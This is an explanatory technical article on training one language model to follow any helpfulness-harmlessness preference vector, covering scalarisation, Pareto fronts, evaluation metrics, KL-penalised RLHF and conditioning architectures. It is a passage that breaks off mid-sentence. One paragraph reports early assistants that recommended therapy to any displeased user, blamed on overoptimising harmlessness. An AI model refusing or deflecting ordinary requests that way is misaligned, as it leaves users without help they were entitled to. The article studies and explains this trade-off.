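# Preference-conditioned generative policies: training one model to follow any preference vector at inference time

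## Why one model should serve many trade-offs

A preference-conditioned policy is a single generative model that takes, along with its ordinary input, a set of weights for how much each of several objectives matters, and adjusts its output to match. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is whatever turns a situation into an action. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the text it produces. Developers train the model under many weightings so that a user can later request a balance that wasn't used in training, without retraining the model. Control researchers had fed weights into a learned controller by 2011, and others have since applied the idea to language models, where the two objectives are usually helpfulness and harmlessness.

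### Helpful against harmless

Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict even on ordinary requests. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) asked a preference-conditioned model "What are some animals i can hunt for fun?" With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed animals such as deer, ducks and elk. With the weight split evenly, it gave a similar list and added advice about licences and local law. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused. A hunting-supplies shop and a primary school could reasonably want different answers from these three.

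Some requests put helpfulness and harmlessness in direct conflict. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank each pair of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. In one example, a question about how to become a serial killer, the two rankings are opposite because the fuller and better organised answer is also the harmful one.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained models to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and models trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance at judging the other. Some of their early assistants recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The team blamed too much optimisation for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and partly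 fixed the problem by adding more helpfulness prompts to training. They also found that larger models learned both qualities from mixed data more easily, so some of the conflict seems to come from limited model capacity.

The tension between helpfulness and harmlessness persists, at least in small models. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 scoring models on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both. On average, the mixed model got right about 57% of the helpfulness items and 62% of the harmlessness items that at least one single-purpose model judged correctly. This comparison is demanding because two models with opposite leanings will together get many items right, so a mixed model can fall well short of their combined total without being worse than either one. The study also used only GPT-2 and SmolLM2 models, all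 under two billion parameters, while Bai and colleagues tested models with up to 52 billion.

A larger model may well resolve the part of the conflict that comes from confusion, but the part that comes from people wanting different things will remain. Bai and colleagues chose a single balance for every user when they added helpfulness prompts. The same difficulty arises wherever the right weights are unknown at training time or likely to change later. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of a wind farm, where more power means more wear on the turbines, and of military purchasing, where priorities change with the government.

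### Four answers and a weighted sum

Some vocabulary makes the problem precise. Each answer receives a reward vector, the list of its scores, one per objective. A preference vector *w* is a list of non-negative weights, one per objective, that sum to one. The set of all preference vectors is the preference simplex: for two objectives it is a line segment running from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and for three it is a triangle with one objective at each corner. Linear scalarisation turns a reward vector into a single number by taking the weighted sum:

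*r*(*w*) = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*r*ₘ

One outcome Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes that no other outcome dominates, so moving along it improves one objective only by worsening another.

Suppose a prompt has four candidate answers. A gives the user everything without caution, B answers with safeguards, C is a polite refusal, and D is a vague answer somewhere between B and C. The weight on helpfulness is *w*, and the weight on harmlessness is 1 − *w*.

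| Answer | Helpful | Harmless | Weighted score | Wins when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.9*w* | *w* > 2/3 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1/3 < *w* < 2/3 |
| C | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1 − 0.9*w* | *w* < 1/3 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.4*w* | never |

C scores best until *w* reaches one-third, where 1 − 0.9*w* = 0.7 and B matches it. B then scores best until two-thirds, where 0.1 + 0.9*w* = 0.7, and A scores best after that. D is never the best answer, because it does not beat C until *w* passes 0.4, and B beats it whenever *w* is above 0.25. Plotted against *w*, the best available score falls from 1.0 to 0.7, stays flat through the middle third and climbs back to 1.0. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) shows that the best score under linear weights is always a convex curve made of straight pieces. In this example, the pieces are the scores of C, B and A.

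Nothing dominates D, since B is more helpful but less harmless, and C is more harmless but less helpful. D is therefore on the Pareto front, but no choice of weights will select it, because it lies where the front dips below the straight line from B to C. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a known limit of linear scalarisation, which often misses solutions in the non-convex parts of a front.

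Choosing between B and C with a fair coin gives an average outcome of (0.4, 0.85), which matches D on helpfulness and beats it on harmlessness. More generally, Hayes and colleagues state that when random choice is acceptable, mixtures of the policies that win under some linear weighting are enough to cover every trade-off worth having. Language models already sample their output at random, so the limit doesn't lower average scores here. But each user gets either B or C, which doesn't help someone who needs a middling answer every time. Hayes and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where patients would probably object to a random choice of drug.

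Other formulas can select D. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) notes that most work in the area reduces the rewards to one number, and it lists several alternatives to fixed linear weights for doing so. One is Tchebycheff scalarisation, which picks the answer whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point is smallest. With (1, 1) as the ideal point and weights of 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.8 for the other objective, D's shortfalls of 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.12 and 0.16. Its largest weighted shortfall is therefore 0.16, compared with 0.18 for C, 0.24 for B and 0.72 for A, so the method picks D. Most conditioned language models still use linear weights, which are easy to explain and optimise.

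A weighted sum also lets a gain on one objective offset a loss on another. A wins at helpfulness weights above two-thirds, although its harmlessness score is close to zero. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects to this kind of exchange where safety, privacy or the law is at stake, and recommends treating some requirements as conditions to meet before weighing objectives. A harmlessness floor of 0.5 would exclude A, and B would win at every helpfulness weight above one-third.

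The weights also depend on the units. If harmlessness ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the switch from C to B would move from 0.33 to 0.83, and the switch from B to A from 0.67 to 0.95. Equal weights therefore mean little until the scores are on a common scale.

The most important consequence for training is that many weightings can share one best answer. As *w* goes from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, C wins four times, B three times and A four times, so eleven evenly spaced weightings give only three distinct outcomes. Between 0.3 and 0.4, the outcome jumps from (0.1, 1.0) to (0.7, 0.7). Engineers ran into this problem long before language models. The standard reference is Das and Dennis (1997), *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, which Lee and colleagues cite for the point that evenly spread weights give very unevenly spread points on the front. Hayes and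 colleagues saw the same thing in a simulated dam that had to supply water without causing floods. They drew 30 weightings uniformly at random and trained a controller for each, and the vast majority of the results landed around a single point. *SURF* (2026) addresses the problem by adjusting the weights until the outcomes are evenly spaced.

### Measuring a whole range of trade-offs

A model that serves many preferences has no single score, so researchers usually sweep the preference vector across a grid, average each objective over a set of test prompts at every grid point, and summarise the resulting points.

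The most common summary is hypervolume, the area (or volume, with three or more objectives) of outcome space that the results dominate, measured from a fixed reference point. With the origin as the reference point, each of the answers A, B and C dominates the rectangle between itself and the origin, and the hypervolume is the area those rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. Along the helpfulness axis, the covered height is 1.0 from 0 to 0.1 (set by C), 0.7 from 0.1 to 0.7 (set by B) and 0.1 from 0.7 to 1.0 (set by A). The total is 0.10 + 0.42 + 0.03 = 0.55.

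Adding D raises the hypervolume to 0.58, even though no user with linear preferences would pick D. Hayes and colleagues advise against hypervolume partly for this reason. Hypervolume also depends on the reference point, so comparing it across papers is mostly pointless. Lee and colleagues, for example, set their reference point slightly below the worst score any competing method received, so adding a worse competitor would change their figures.

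A bigger problem with hypervolume is that it ignores which preference vector produced which scores. Mean weighted return, which Lee and colleagues call the inner product, takes this into account. It is the model's scores under each preference vector, weighted by that same vector and averaged over the grid. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) provides two further measures, which describe how scores change as the weights change. Span is the difference between the highest and lowest mean score on an objective across the sweep. A reversal is a step at which an objective's weight rises but its mean score falls.

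Three imaginary models, each tested on the eleven weightings from 0 to 1, show how the measures differ. The first gives the best answer for each weighting. The second swaps A and C, so it refuses when the user wants help and answers in full when the user wants caution. The third always gives B.

| Model | Hypervolume | Mean weighted return | Span, each objective | Reversals, each objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
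| Best answer each time | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A and C swapped | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Always B | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

The swapped model looks perfect on hypervolume and span, and the model that ignores its user completely is only a little behind on hypervolume. *Conditional Language Policy* (Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, 2024) separates two goals that a single number tends to blur: pushing the front outwards, which means better answers at every weighting, and stretching it, which means a wider choice. Measuring steerability, meaning how far and how reliably outcomes move in the requested direction, requires both span and reversals.

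A wide span can also add nothing useful. Karouzos and Aletras compared their method with one built from separately trained parts, using maths problems with formatting instructions. Accuracy varied by 0.767 over the sweep for the other method and by 0.483 for theirs. But the other method had a lower hypervolume, 0.823 against 0.890, because its extra range was at the low-accuracy end.

These measures all average over many prompts, and single answers are noisier. When Karouzos and Aletras asked one of their models about manipulation in marketing, the answer's harmlessness score rose from 5.8 to 7.8 as the weight on harmlessness dropped from 0.5 to 0.

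### What a separate model for each preference costs

In practice, the scores come from trained models rather than a table. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people comparing pairs of answers. Developers fit a reward model, which gives each answer *y* a score *r*(*y*), to these comparisons. The predicted probability that people prefer answer *y* to answer *z* is usually 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(*z*) − *r*(*y*))). The language model then generates answers, and a learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

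Several algorithms do this. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) compares each answer's reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward, and limits how much each update can change the model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the learned estimate and instead samples several answers to the same prompt, then compares each answer's reward with those of the rest of the group. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model because it trains directly on the preference comparisons, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

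Most versions include a KL penalty, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution over answers has moved from where it started. The penalty discourages the model from drifting into strange text that happens to please a flawed reward model. For a fixed preference vector, then, training maximises

average of *r*(*w*) − β × KL(current model ‖ starting model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty also softens the sharp thresholds of the four-answer example. The exact solution gives each answer its original probability multiplied by e^(*r*(*w*)/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If all four answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, then moving the helpfulness weight from 0.3 to 0.4 takes C from 42% to 25% and B from 31% to 46%. Without the penalty the model would switch outright from C to B.

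Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the resources needed for all of this. Developers freeze the model's large weight matrices and train a small addition to each, the product of two thin matrices.

The obvious way to serve many preferences is to fix one preference vector, run RLHF on the weighted reward, and repeat for the next vector. Researchers call this multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF), and each resulting model is a specialist. MORLHF is the natural baseline because each specialist can use its full capacity for one balance. If training finds the optimum and all the weights are positive, the result is on the Pareto front. This guarantee can fail when a weight is zero. With no weight on harmlessness, for example, an answer scoring (1.0, 0.3) only ties with A, so training does not favor it over A.

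The problem is that the number of runs grows quickly with the number of objectives. Steps of one-tenth give 11 preference vectors for two objectives and "*M* + 9 choose *M* − 1" for *M* objectives. Lee and colleagues used 101.94 GPU hours for eleven MORLHF runs with a seven-billion-parameter model, or about 9.3 hours each. The last column of the table below extrapolates from that rate.

| Objectives | Preference vectors in steps of 0.1 | GPU hours at 9.3 per run |
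|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 102 |
| 3 | 66 | 612 |
| 4 | 286 | 2,650 |
| 5 | 1,001 | 9,277 |

Their single conditioned model took 8.95 GPU hours for the whole two-objective range. Karouzos and Aletras used a coarser grid and report a smaller, fivefold saving. Their five specialists needed five runs and 160,000 generated answers, while one conditioned model needed one run and 32,000 answers. Storage is a weaker argument for a single model than it used to be, because with LoRA the five specialists added only 33.1 million parameters to a nine-billion-parameter model, less than half of one percent. The saving is mainly in training, and with specialists, a user whose preference falls between two of them still has to use one that doesn't quite match.

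A full grid is also wasteful. In the example with four answers, three models would have covered all eleven weightings. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) looks for a small portfolio of models that serves the whole simplex well. Another way to train fewer models is to train one specialist per objective and blend them on request. But nobody knows in advance which few weightings will matter, and Wang and colleagues point out that the number of policies needed for full coverage can, in theory, grow exponentially with the number of objectives. Their proposal relies on the guess that one large language model, with the preference vector as an extra input, has the capacity to approximate all of those policies at once.

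## The training loop and why it can generalise

To train one model for every preference vector, developers change ordinary RLHF in one respect: they draw a new preference vector at each step and include it in the model's input. Let *J*(*w*, π) be the quantity that a specialist for *w* maximises, the average weighted reward minus the KL penalty. A conditioned model with parameters θ maximises the average of that quantity over preference vectors:

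max over θ of E_w [ *J*(*w*, π_θ(· | *x*, *w*)) ]

Here E_w is an average over preference vectors from a distribution the developers choose, and π_θ(· | *x*, *w*) is the model's distribution over answers to the prompt *x*, given *w*. A model with unlimited capacity could maximise this objective by copying the right specialist at every *w*, because its behaviour at one preference vector would not restrict its behaviour at another. A real network uses the same parameters for every *w*, so training at one preference vector also changes its behaviour at others, for better or worse.

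### One step of training

In a GRPO training step, the developers might draw the preference vector (0.8, 0.2), which puts most of the weight on helpfulness, and add it to the prompt. Suppose the model then generates the same four answers as before. Reward models score each answer for helpfulness and harmlessness without using the weights: A (1.0, 0.1), B (0.7, 0.7), C (0.1, 1.0) and D (0.4, 0.8). The weighted sums are then 0.82, 0.70, 0.28 and 0.48, with a mean of 0.57. The update makes A and B more likely, because they scored above the mean, and C and D less likely.

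The next step might draw the preference vector (0.2, 0.8). The same four answers now score 0.28, 0.70, 0.82 and 0.72, with a mean of 0.63, so the update makes A less likely and the other three more likely.

The two updates conflict over A, C and D, and the model can accommodate both only because its input includes the preference vector. Without that vector, the model would learn from the average reward across the random weights. A weighted sum is linear in the weights, so this average equals the reward under the average weights. If the average weights are equal, B earns 0.70, D earns 0.60, and A and C earn 0.55 each, so the model would drift towards giving B to everyone. The same would happen if a bug put one preference vector in the prompt and used an unrelated one for the weighted sum.

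The reward vector doesn't depend on *w*, so developers can re-score an old answer under a new preference vector with almost no extra computation. PPO and GRPO can't make much use of this because they need answers that the current model would give under the current preference vector, and answers generated at a helpfulness weight of 0.8 don't represent well what the model does at 0.2. Q-learning, an older family of control methods, can learn from any recorded experience, and control researchers were the first to take advantage of that.

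### Envelope Q-learning

Early work on multi-objective reinforcement learning mostly trained either one policy for a known preference or a set of policies, one for each region of the simplex. In 2011 Castelletti, Pianosi and Restelli made the preference an input to the learned function, and in 2019 Abels and colleagues did so with a single deep network. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, kept the single network and changed the learning rule.

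Q-learning estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards. The estimates should satisfy the Bellman equation:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r* + γ × (highest *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) over next actions *a*′)

where *s*′ is the next state, γ is a discount slightly below one, and the right-hand side is averaged over possible next states. With several objectives, the network also takes *w* as input, and *Q*(*s*, *a*, *w*) becomes a list of expected returns, one per objective. The simplest extension, which Yang and colleagues call the scalarised update, picks the next action whose returns have the highest weighted sum under *w*. Their envelope update searches over preference vectors as well as actions:

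*Q*(*s*, *a*, *w*) = *r* + γ × (the *Q*(*s*′, *a*′, *w*′) with the highest weighted sum under *w*, over all *a*′ and *w*′)

Suppose the network is training on the preference (0.8, 0.2), and the best returns it currently predicts for that preference from the next state are (0.7, 0.7), a weighted sum of 0.70. While training on (0.9, 0.1), it has already learned to get (1.0, 0.1) from the same state. Under (0.8, 0.2), those returns have a weighted sum of 0.82, so the envelope update uses them immediately. The scalarised update keeps using (0.7, 0.7) until the network's predictions for (0.8, 0.2) improve.

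Preference vectors therefore share training data as well as the network's parameters. Yang and colleagues pair each stored transition (a state, an action, the reward vector and the next state) with a fresh batch of sampled preference vectors, so the same transition is used to train the network for many preferences. The update for one preference vector can also use a good return found under another. They prove that each exact update multiplies the largest error in weighted return by at most γ, so repeated updates converge to the best achievable weighted return for every *w*. In practice, each update searches only the preference vectors in the current batch, and a neural network only approximates the result.

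They tested the method in four domains:

- Deep Sea Treasure, in which a submarine on a small grid trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it.
- Fruit Tree Navigation, a binary tree of depth six whose 64 leaves hold different amounts of six nutrients. Each leaf is the best choice for some preference vector.
- A restaurant-booking dialogue system that balances success against brevity.
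- Super Mario Bros., with separate rewards for progress, time, survival, coins and defeated enemies.

In the table, coverage combines the share of optimal outcomes that a method found with the share of its outcomes that were optimal. Adaptation error is the average relative gap between the weighted return a method achieved and the best possible weighted return.

| Domain | Measure | Scalarised update | Envelope update |
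|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | Coverage (higher is better) | 0.989 | 0.994 |
| Deep Sea Treasure | Adaptation error (lower is better) | 0.165 | 0.152 |
| Fruit Tree | Coverage | 0.914 | 0.987 |
| Fruit Tree | Adaptation error | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| Restaurant dialogue | Average weighted return | 2.38 | 2.65 |
| Super Mario | Average weighted return | 162.7 | 321.2 |

The Deep Sea Treasure results are too close to separate the methods. The Super Mario gap is large, but so is the variation, with a standard deviation of 147 over five runs for the envelope method. The fruit tree gives the clearest result, which makes sense because there is more to gain from sharing discoveries when there are 64 optimal outcomes. In the dialogue task, the conditioned agents succeeded more often as the weight on success rose, whereas the success rate of agents trained for one fixed weighting didn't change.

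### When nobody states the preference

Users may not know their own preference weights, so Yang and colleagues also tried to recover a hidden preference vector from a single overall score. They froze the trained policy, ran it under different preference vectors in the new task, and searched for those that earned the highest score.

The search worked well on the fruit tree. In each of six tasks only one nutrient counted, and after 15 episodes the method put between 0.75 and 0.96 of the weight on the right one. It did less well on Super Mario, where after 100 episodes the largest weight was on the right objective in three of five game variants. In the variant that rewarded only defeating enemies, the method put 0.39 of the weight on coins and 0.23 on enemies.

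This is difficult partly because many preference vectors share the same best answer. In the four-answer example, a helpfulness weight of 0.7 cannot be distinguished from one of 1.0 using scores for A, however many are collected. Confusing the two is harmless as long as the task stays the same, but it matters if someone reads the inferred weights as a description of what the user values.

In *Preference Orchestrator*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) train a small network to predict a language model's preference vector from the prompt alone. To create the network's training targets, they score answers that people preferred on every objective and turn each answer's scores into weights that sum to one, with higher scores getting more weight. The network's predictions then replace random preference vectors during the language model's training. In a test with equal weights on two objectives, their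 seven-billion-parameter model scored 0.57 on harmlessness and 2.10 on helpfulness, compared with 0.34 and 2.00 for a similar method with random preference vectors.

Weights computed from reward scores may reflect the scale of the reward model more than anyone's priorities. Under this conversion (at a temperature of one), an answer that scores 2.0 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness gets a helpfulness weight of 0.82, even if every possible answer to that prompt would score about 2.0 for helpfulness. In *Meta-Aligner*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that weights taken directly from reward scores gave worse results than random ones. They train the weight-predicting network jointly with the language model so that the predicted weights change as the model improves.

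Either way, the prediction is at best a sensible default for the prompt, so the hunting-supplies shop and the primary school would get the same prediction.

### Smooth scores and sudden changes in behaviour

Developers can train a conditioned model on only finitely many preference vectors, so it has to generalise to the rest. The best argument that it can starts with the best achievable weighted score. As in the four-answer example, this score is the highest of several straight lines, so it is convex and continuous.

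Convexity also limits how much a model can lose between two training points. Suppose training covers only the helpfulness weights 0.3 and 0.4, where C and B score highest, at 0.73 and 0.70 respectively. A convex curve never rises above the straight line between two of its points, so no policy can score more than 0.715 at a weight of 0.35. B scores 0.70 there and C scores 0.685, so a model that reuses either policy at 0.35 is within 0.03 of the best possible score.

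The answers themselves don't change smoothly, though. The best answer switches from C to B at one-third, where B, C and any random mixture of the two are equally good, so there is no unique best policy. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) point out in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* that weighted sums have this problem in general, and that earlier single-network methods typically assume a regular relationship between preferences and policies without verifying it.

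Training a model only at 0.3 and 0.4 doesn't determine where between them it should switch. If it switches at 0.38 instead of one-third, its weighted score is never more than 0.042 below the best, but a user at 0.37 gets a refusal instead of the correct response, a useful reply with safeguards. Such mistakes will barely affect evaluations based on mean weighted return.

### What the KL penalty smooths

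The KL penalty softens these jumps, as the four-answer example showed earlier. To see why, rewrite the objective for a fixed prompt as

*J*(*w*, π) = β log *Z*(*w*) − β × KL(π ‖ π_w)

where

π_w(*y* | *x*) = π_ref(*y* | *x*) × exp(*w*·*r* / β) / *Z*(*w*)

In these formulas, π_ref is the starting model, *w*·*r* is the weighted reward of answer *y*, and *Z*(*w*) makes the probabilities sum to one. The first term of *J* doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL term is zero only when π equals π_w, so π_w is the unique best policy. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) proves the same formula with costs in place of rewards.

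With β = 0.1 and four answers that start out equally likely, the optimal model behaves as follows:

| Helpfulness weight | A | B | C | D | Mean helpfulness | Mean harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4% | 84% | 11% | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 0% | 18% | 60% | 22% | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 55% | 12% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 75% | 22% | 0% | 2% | 0.91 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0.98 | 0.13 |

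Every probability now changes gradually. No linear weighting selects D without the penalty, but with it D gets about a fifth of the probability at equal weights, because its score isn't far below B's.

The formula also gives a stronger reason to expect generalisation than continuity alone, because the logarithm of the odds between any two answers is linear in *w*. For example, the odds of A against B are e⁻⁶ with no weight on helpfulness and e³ with all the weight on it. At equal weights they must be e^−1.5, or 0.22, which matches the 12% and 55% in the table. In principle, then, the optimal policies at the corners of the simplex determine every optimal policy in between. However, language models produce answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the best probability for the next token depends on all the ways the answer could continue. Those probabilities are smooth in *w*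 but don't follow the linear rule.

The policy's smoothness depends on β. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves that with an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness and is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a uniform starting policy, the optimal policy is unique and Lipschitz-continuous in the rewards. This means the policy changes by at most a constant times the change in the rewards. In the KL formula, a given change in the weights shifts the log-odds in proportion to 1/β. With β = 0.01, moving the helpfulness weight from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers the probability of C from 95% to 0.2%, which is a jump for most purposes.

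The drawback of a larger β is that it ties the model more closely to its starting point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that, in the extreme case, an answer with zero probability in the starting model stays at zero, whatever its reward. A conditioned model also can't offer much of a behaviour that its starting model almost never produces. If A started at 0.1% instead of 25%, with the others sharing the rest equally, it would reach only about 0.9% at a helpfulness weight of 0.8, compared with 75% in the table.

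The penalty can even cause reversals, where putting more weight on an objective lowers its mean score. For example, a prompt might have two answers that are equally likely before training, one scoring 0.1 for helpfulness and 1.0 for harmlessness, the other scoring zero on both. With β = 0.1 and all the weight on harmlessness, the model almost always gives the better answer, and mean helpfulness is 0.10. With all the weight on helpfulness, the probability of the better answer falls to 73%, and mean helpfulness falls to 0.07. This happens because the two answers differ so little in helpfulness that the penalty keeps the model closer to its starting point. A reversal in an experiment therefore doesn't always mean that training failed.

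### Tchebycheff weights

Another way to avoid jumps is to replace the weighted sum with Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. Suppose the ideal is again (1, 1), but the rule now applies to average scores and the model can mix answers at random. At a helpfulness weight of 0.2, the best policy gives B half the time and C half the time. Its average scores are (0.4, 0.85), and both weighted shortfalls equal 0.12. As the helpfulness weight rises to 0.5, the share of B rises steadily to 100%. A then gradually replaces B, reaching a 50% share at a weight of 0.8, so the average scores move along the front without jumping.

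Kubo and colleagues study a smoothed version. If *f*ₖ is the average return on objective *k* and *I*ₖ is its ideal value, the policy maximises

−τ log Σₖ exp(*w*ₖ(*I*ₖ − *f*ₖ) / τ)

where τ controls the smoothing. According to *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026), a very small τ gives the original Tchebycheff rule, and a very large one approaches the ordinary weighted sum.

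Kubo and colleagues prove that each preference vector has exactly one best return vector under this rule, that it lies on the Pareto front, and that every point on the front is best for some preference vector. The best return vector is unique because the exponentials are curved, so if two different return vectors tied for best, a random mixture of their policies would score higher than either. They also prove that the best return vector is Lipschitz-continuous in *w*.

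The conditions are fairly strict. The problem must have finitely many states and actions, and it must be possible to set the policy's action probabilities separately in each state. For the continuity result, every weight must be at least some fixed positive amount, and the ideal point must lie strictly above every achievable return. The result concerns average returns, so a user at 0.2 in the example still gets either a refusal or a useful answer, chosen at random.

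The guarantee is also numerically weak. With returns between 0 and 1, ideal values of 1.1 and weights of at least 0.1, the proof's formula gives a Lipschitz constant of about 620 when τ is 1 and about 6.5 million when τ is 0.1. Even the smaller constant allows a 0.01 change in the weights to move the returns by about 6, though they only range from 0 to 1. Actual changes can be far smaller. In the example with A, B and C, neither average score ever changes by more than 1.8 times the change in the helpfulness weight. But developers can't use the theorem to decide how closely to space their training preferences.

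Kubo and colleagues then tested neural-network versions on eight tasks with discrete actions and between two and six objectives. They trained six methods for two million steps on each task, with eight random seeds. Their main method had the best average rank on hypervolume, 1.75, compared with 4.25 for linear weights. It came first on three tasks, second on four and third on one.

The main method's lead nearly disappeared on expected utility, which averages how well a method serves a range of preference vectors. Its average rank was 3.12, against 3.38 for the runner-up and 3.88 for linear weights, with an uncertainty of about half a rank on each figure. It came last on the lunar-lander task, where linear weights came second. So the method found a better range of outcomes, but it wasn't clearly better at matching each preference vector to the right outcome. The tests also didn't measure whether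 the trained networks changed smoothly with *w*, which is what the theorem is about.

Two other papers give the approach some support. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for preference-conditioned policies, found that smooth Tchebycheff was the most robust, as measured by hypervolume, when the front was highly non-convex. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the coverage result to policies that must also satisfy safety constraints.

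### One network for every optimum

All these arguments describe the ideal policy at each preference vector. They apply to a trained model only if one network can come close to every one of those policies. More precisely, some setting of the parameters θ must satisfy

*J*(*w*, π_w) − *J*(*w*, π_θ(· | *x*, *w*)) ≤ ε

for every *w*, with a small ε. This is the realisability condition. If it holds, the parameters that maximise the conditioned objective fall short of the ideal by at most ε on average, because they do at least as well on average as the parameters in the condition. Training still has to find them, and an average can hide local failures. An average gap of 0.01 is compatible with a gap of 0.1 on a tenth of the preference vectors and none on the rest.

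With a KL penalty, the gap is exactly β times the KL divergence from the model's policy to the ideal one. In the four-answer example, if the user asked for a helpfulness weight of 0.8 and the model still behaved as if the weights were equal, the gap would be 0.11, compared with an ideal *J* of 0.71.

A model's design can prevent it from closely matching the ideal policy. In Meta-Aligner, a small network turns the preference vector into an adjustment that the model adds to its last internal layer, before it computes the probabilities of the next token. Xu and colleagues freeze the rest of the language model during the main training phase. For a given preference vector, the adjustment therefore changes the odds between any two tokens by the same factor at every position and in every prompt. If more weight on harmlessness doubles the odds of "Sorry" against "Sure" as the first word of a reply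 about weapons, it also doubles them for a reply about soup. The ideal policy would change the first reply much more than the second. The model can still produce different answers, since an early change in wording affects everything that follows, but it can't match the ideal policy for every prompt.

More flexible networks may have limits too. Yang and colleagues varied the depth of their fruit tree, and with it the number of outcomes that one network had to cover. Both the scalarised and the envelope methods were close to optimal with 32 leaves, but had lower coverage and larger errors with 128. Every version trained for 5,000 episodes, so the larger trees also got less training per leaf. The worse results could therefore come from too little training, too little capacity, or both.

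## How the preference vector enters the model

A conditioned model can match the ideal policy at every preference vector only if the vector can change the right parts of the model's computation. Developers can write the preference weights into the prompt without changing the network's structure, or use them to change the network's parameters. The choice affects how quickly the model learns to respond to the vector and how much storage and compute the model needs.

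### Text and special tokens

The simplest way to give the model a preference vector is to write it into the prompt, which requires no other change to the network. Lee and colleagues begin each input with a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." They follow it with a short instruction to favour the objectives with higher weights, a plain description of each objective, and finally the user's question.

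According to Lee and colleagues, *One Model for All* and the DPO-based method MO-ODPO both put the preference vector in the prompt, as ordinary text or as special tokens. Developers add these tokens to the model's vocabulary to represent the preference, and the model learns what they mean during training.

One advantage of writing the preference weights as ordinary text is that a model that follows instructions already has some idea of what "80% harmless" means. But each weight is only a few characters among hundreds, and nothing in the architecture makes "79%" and "81%" produce similar behaviour, so the model has to learn that from examples.

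The wording of the prompt also affects the results. In their prompted baseline, Wang and colleagues wrote each weight five times ("factuality: 0.4 0.4 0.4 0.4 0.4") to increase the model's attention to it. This helped, but adding more repetitions didn't always improve the results further. When Lee and colleagues removed the descriptions of the objectives and kept only the percentages, their model covered less of the range at the extremes. A poor result from one prompt is therefore weak evidence against prompting in general.

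### Hypernetworks

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs another network's weights, or adjustments to them. It can take a preference vector and produce a model for it. Lee and colleagues cite *Learning the Pareto Front with Hypernetworks* (2021), by Navon and others, as an example of covering the whole preference space this way.

Generating every weight of a large language model is impractical. Even a single linear layer that turned two preference weights into seven billion model weights would need 14 billion parameters of its own. *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (2024) uses a hypernetwork to rescale the existing parameters instead:

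θ′ = θ ⊙ τ, with τ = *h*(*D*)

Here θ is the language model's parameters, *h* is the hypernetwork, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so an entry of 1.1 in τ makes the matching parameter 10% larger. The input *D* is a set of comparisons that one user has made between pairs of answers. Users therefore don't need to state any weights, but they also can't adjust the model's behavior directly. If the hypernetwork took *w* as input instead of *D*, the same design would be a preference-conditioned policy.

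The simplest hypernetwork of all just takes a weighted sum of stored parameters:

θ(*w*) = *w*₁θ₁ + *w*₂θ₂

Most of the parameter-based methods for language models are versions of this. They differ mainly in how much of the network they mix.

### Panacea

In Panacea, which Zhong and colleagues introduced in 2024, only a small part of a low-rank adapter depends on the preference vector. The matrix that the adapter adds is a sum of rank-one matrices, each the product of a column and a row, scaled by a singular value. Panacea trains some of these singular values and sets the others from the preference vector.

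Karouzos and Aletras built a version for two objectives with eight shared pieces and two that depend on the preference. Apart from a constant factor, each adapted matrix is

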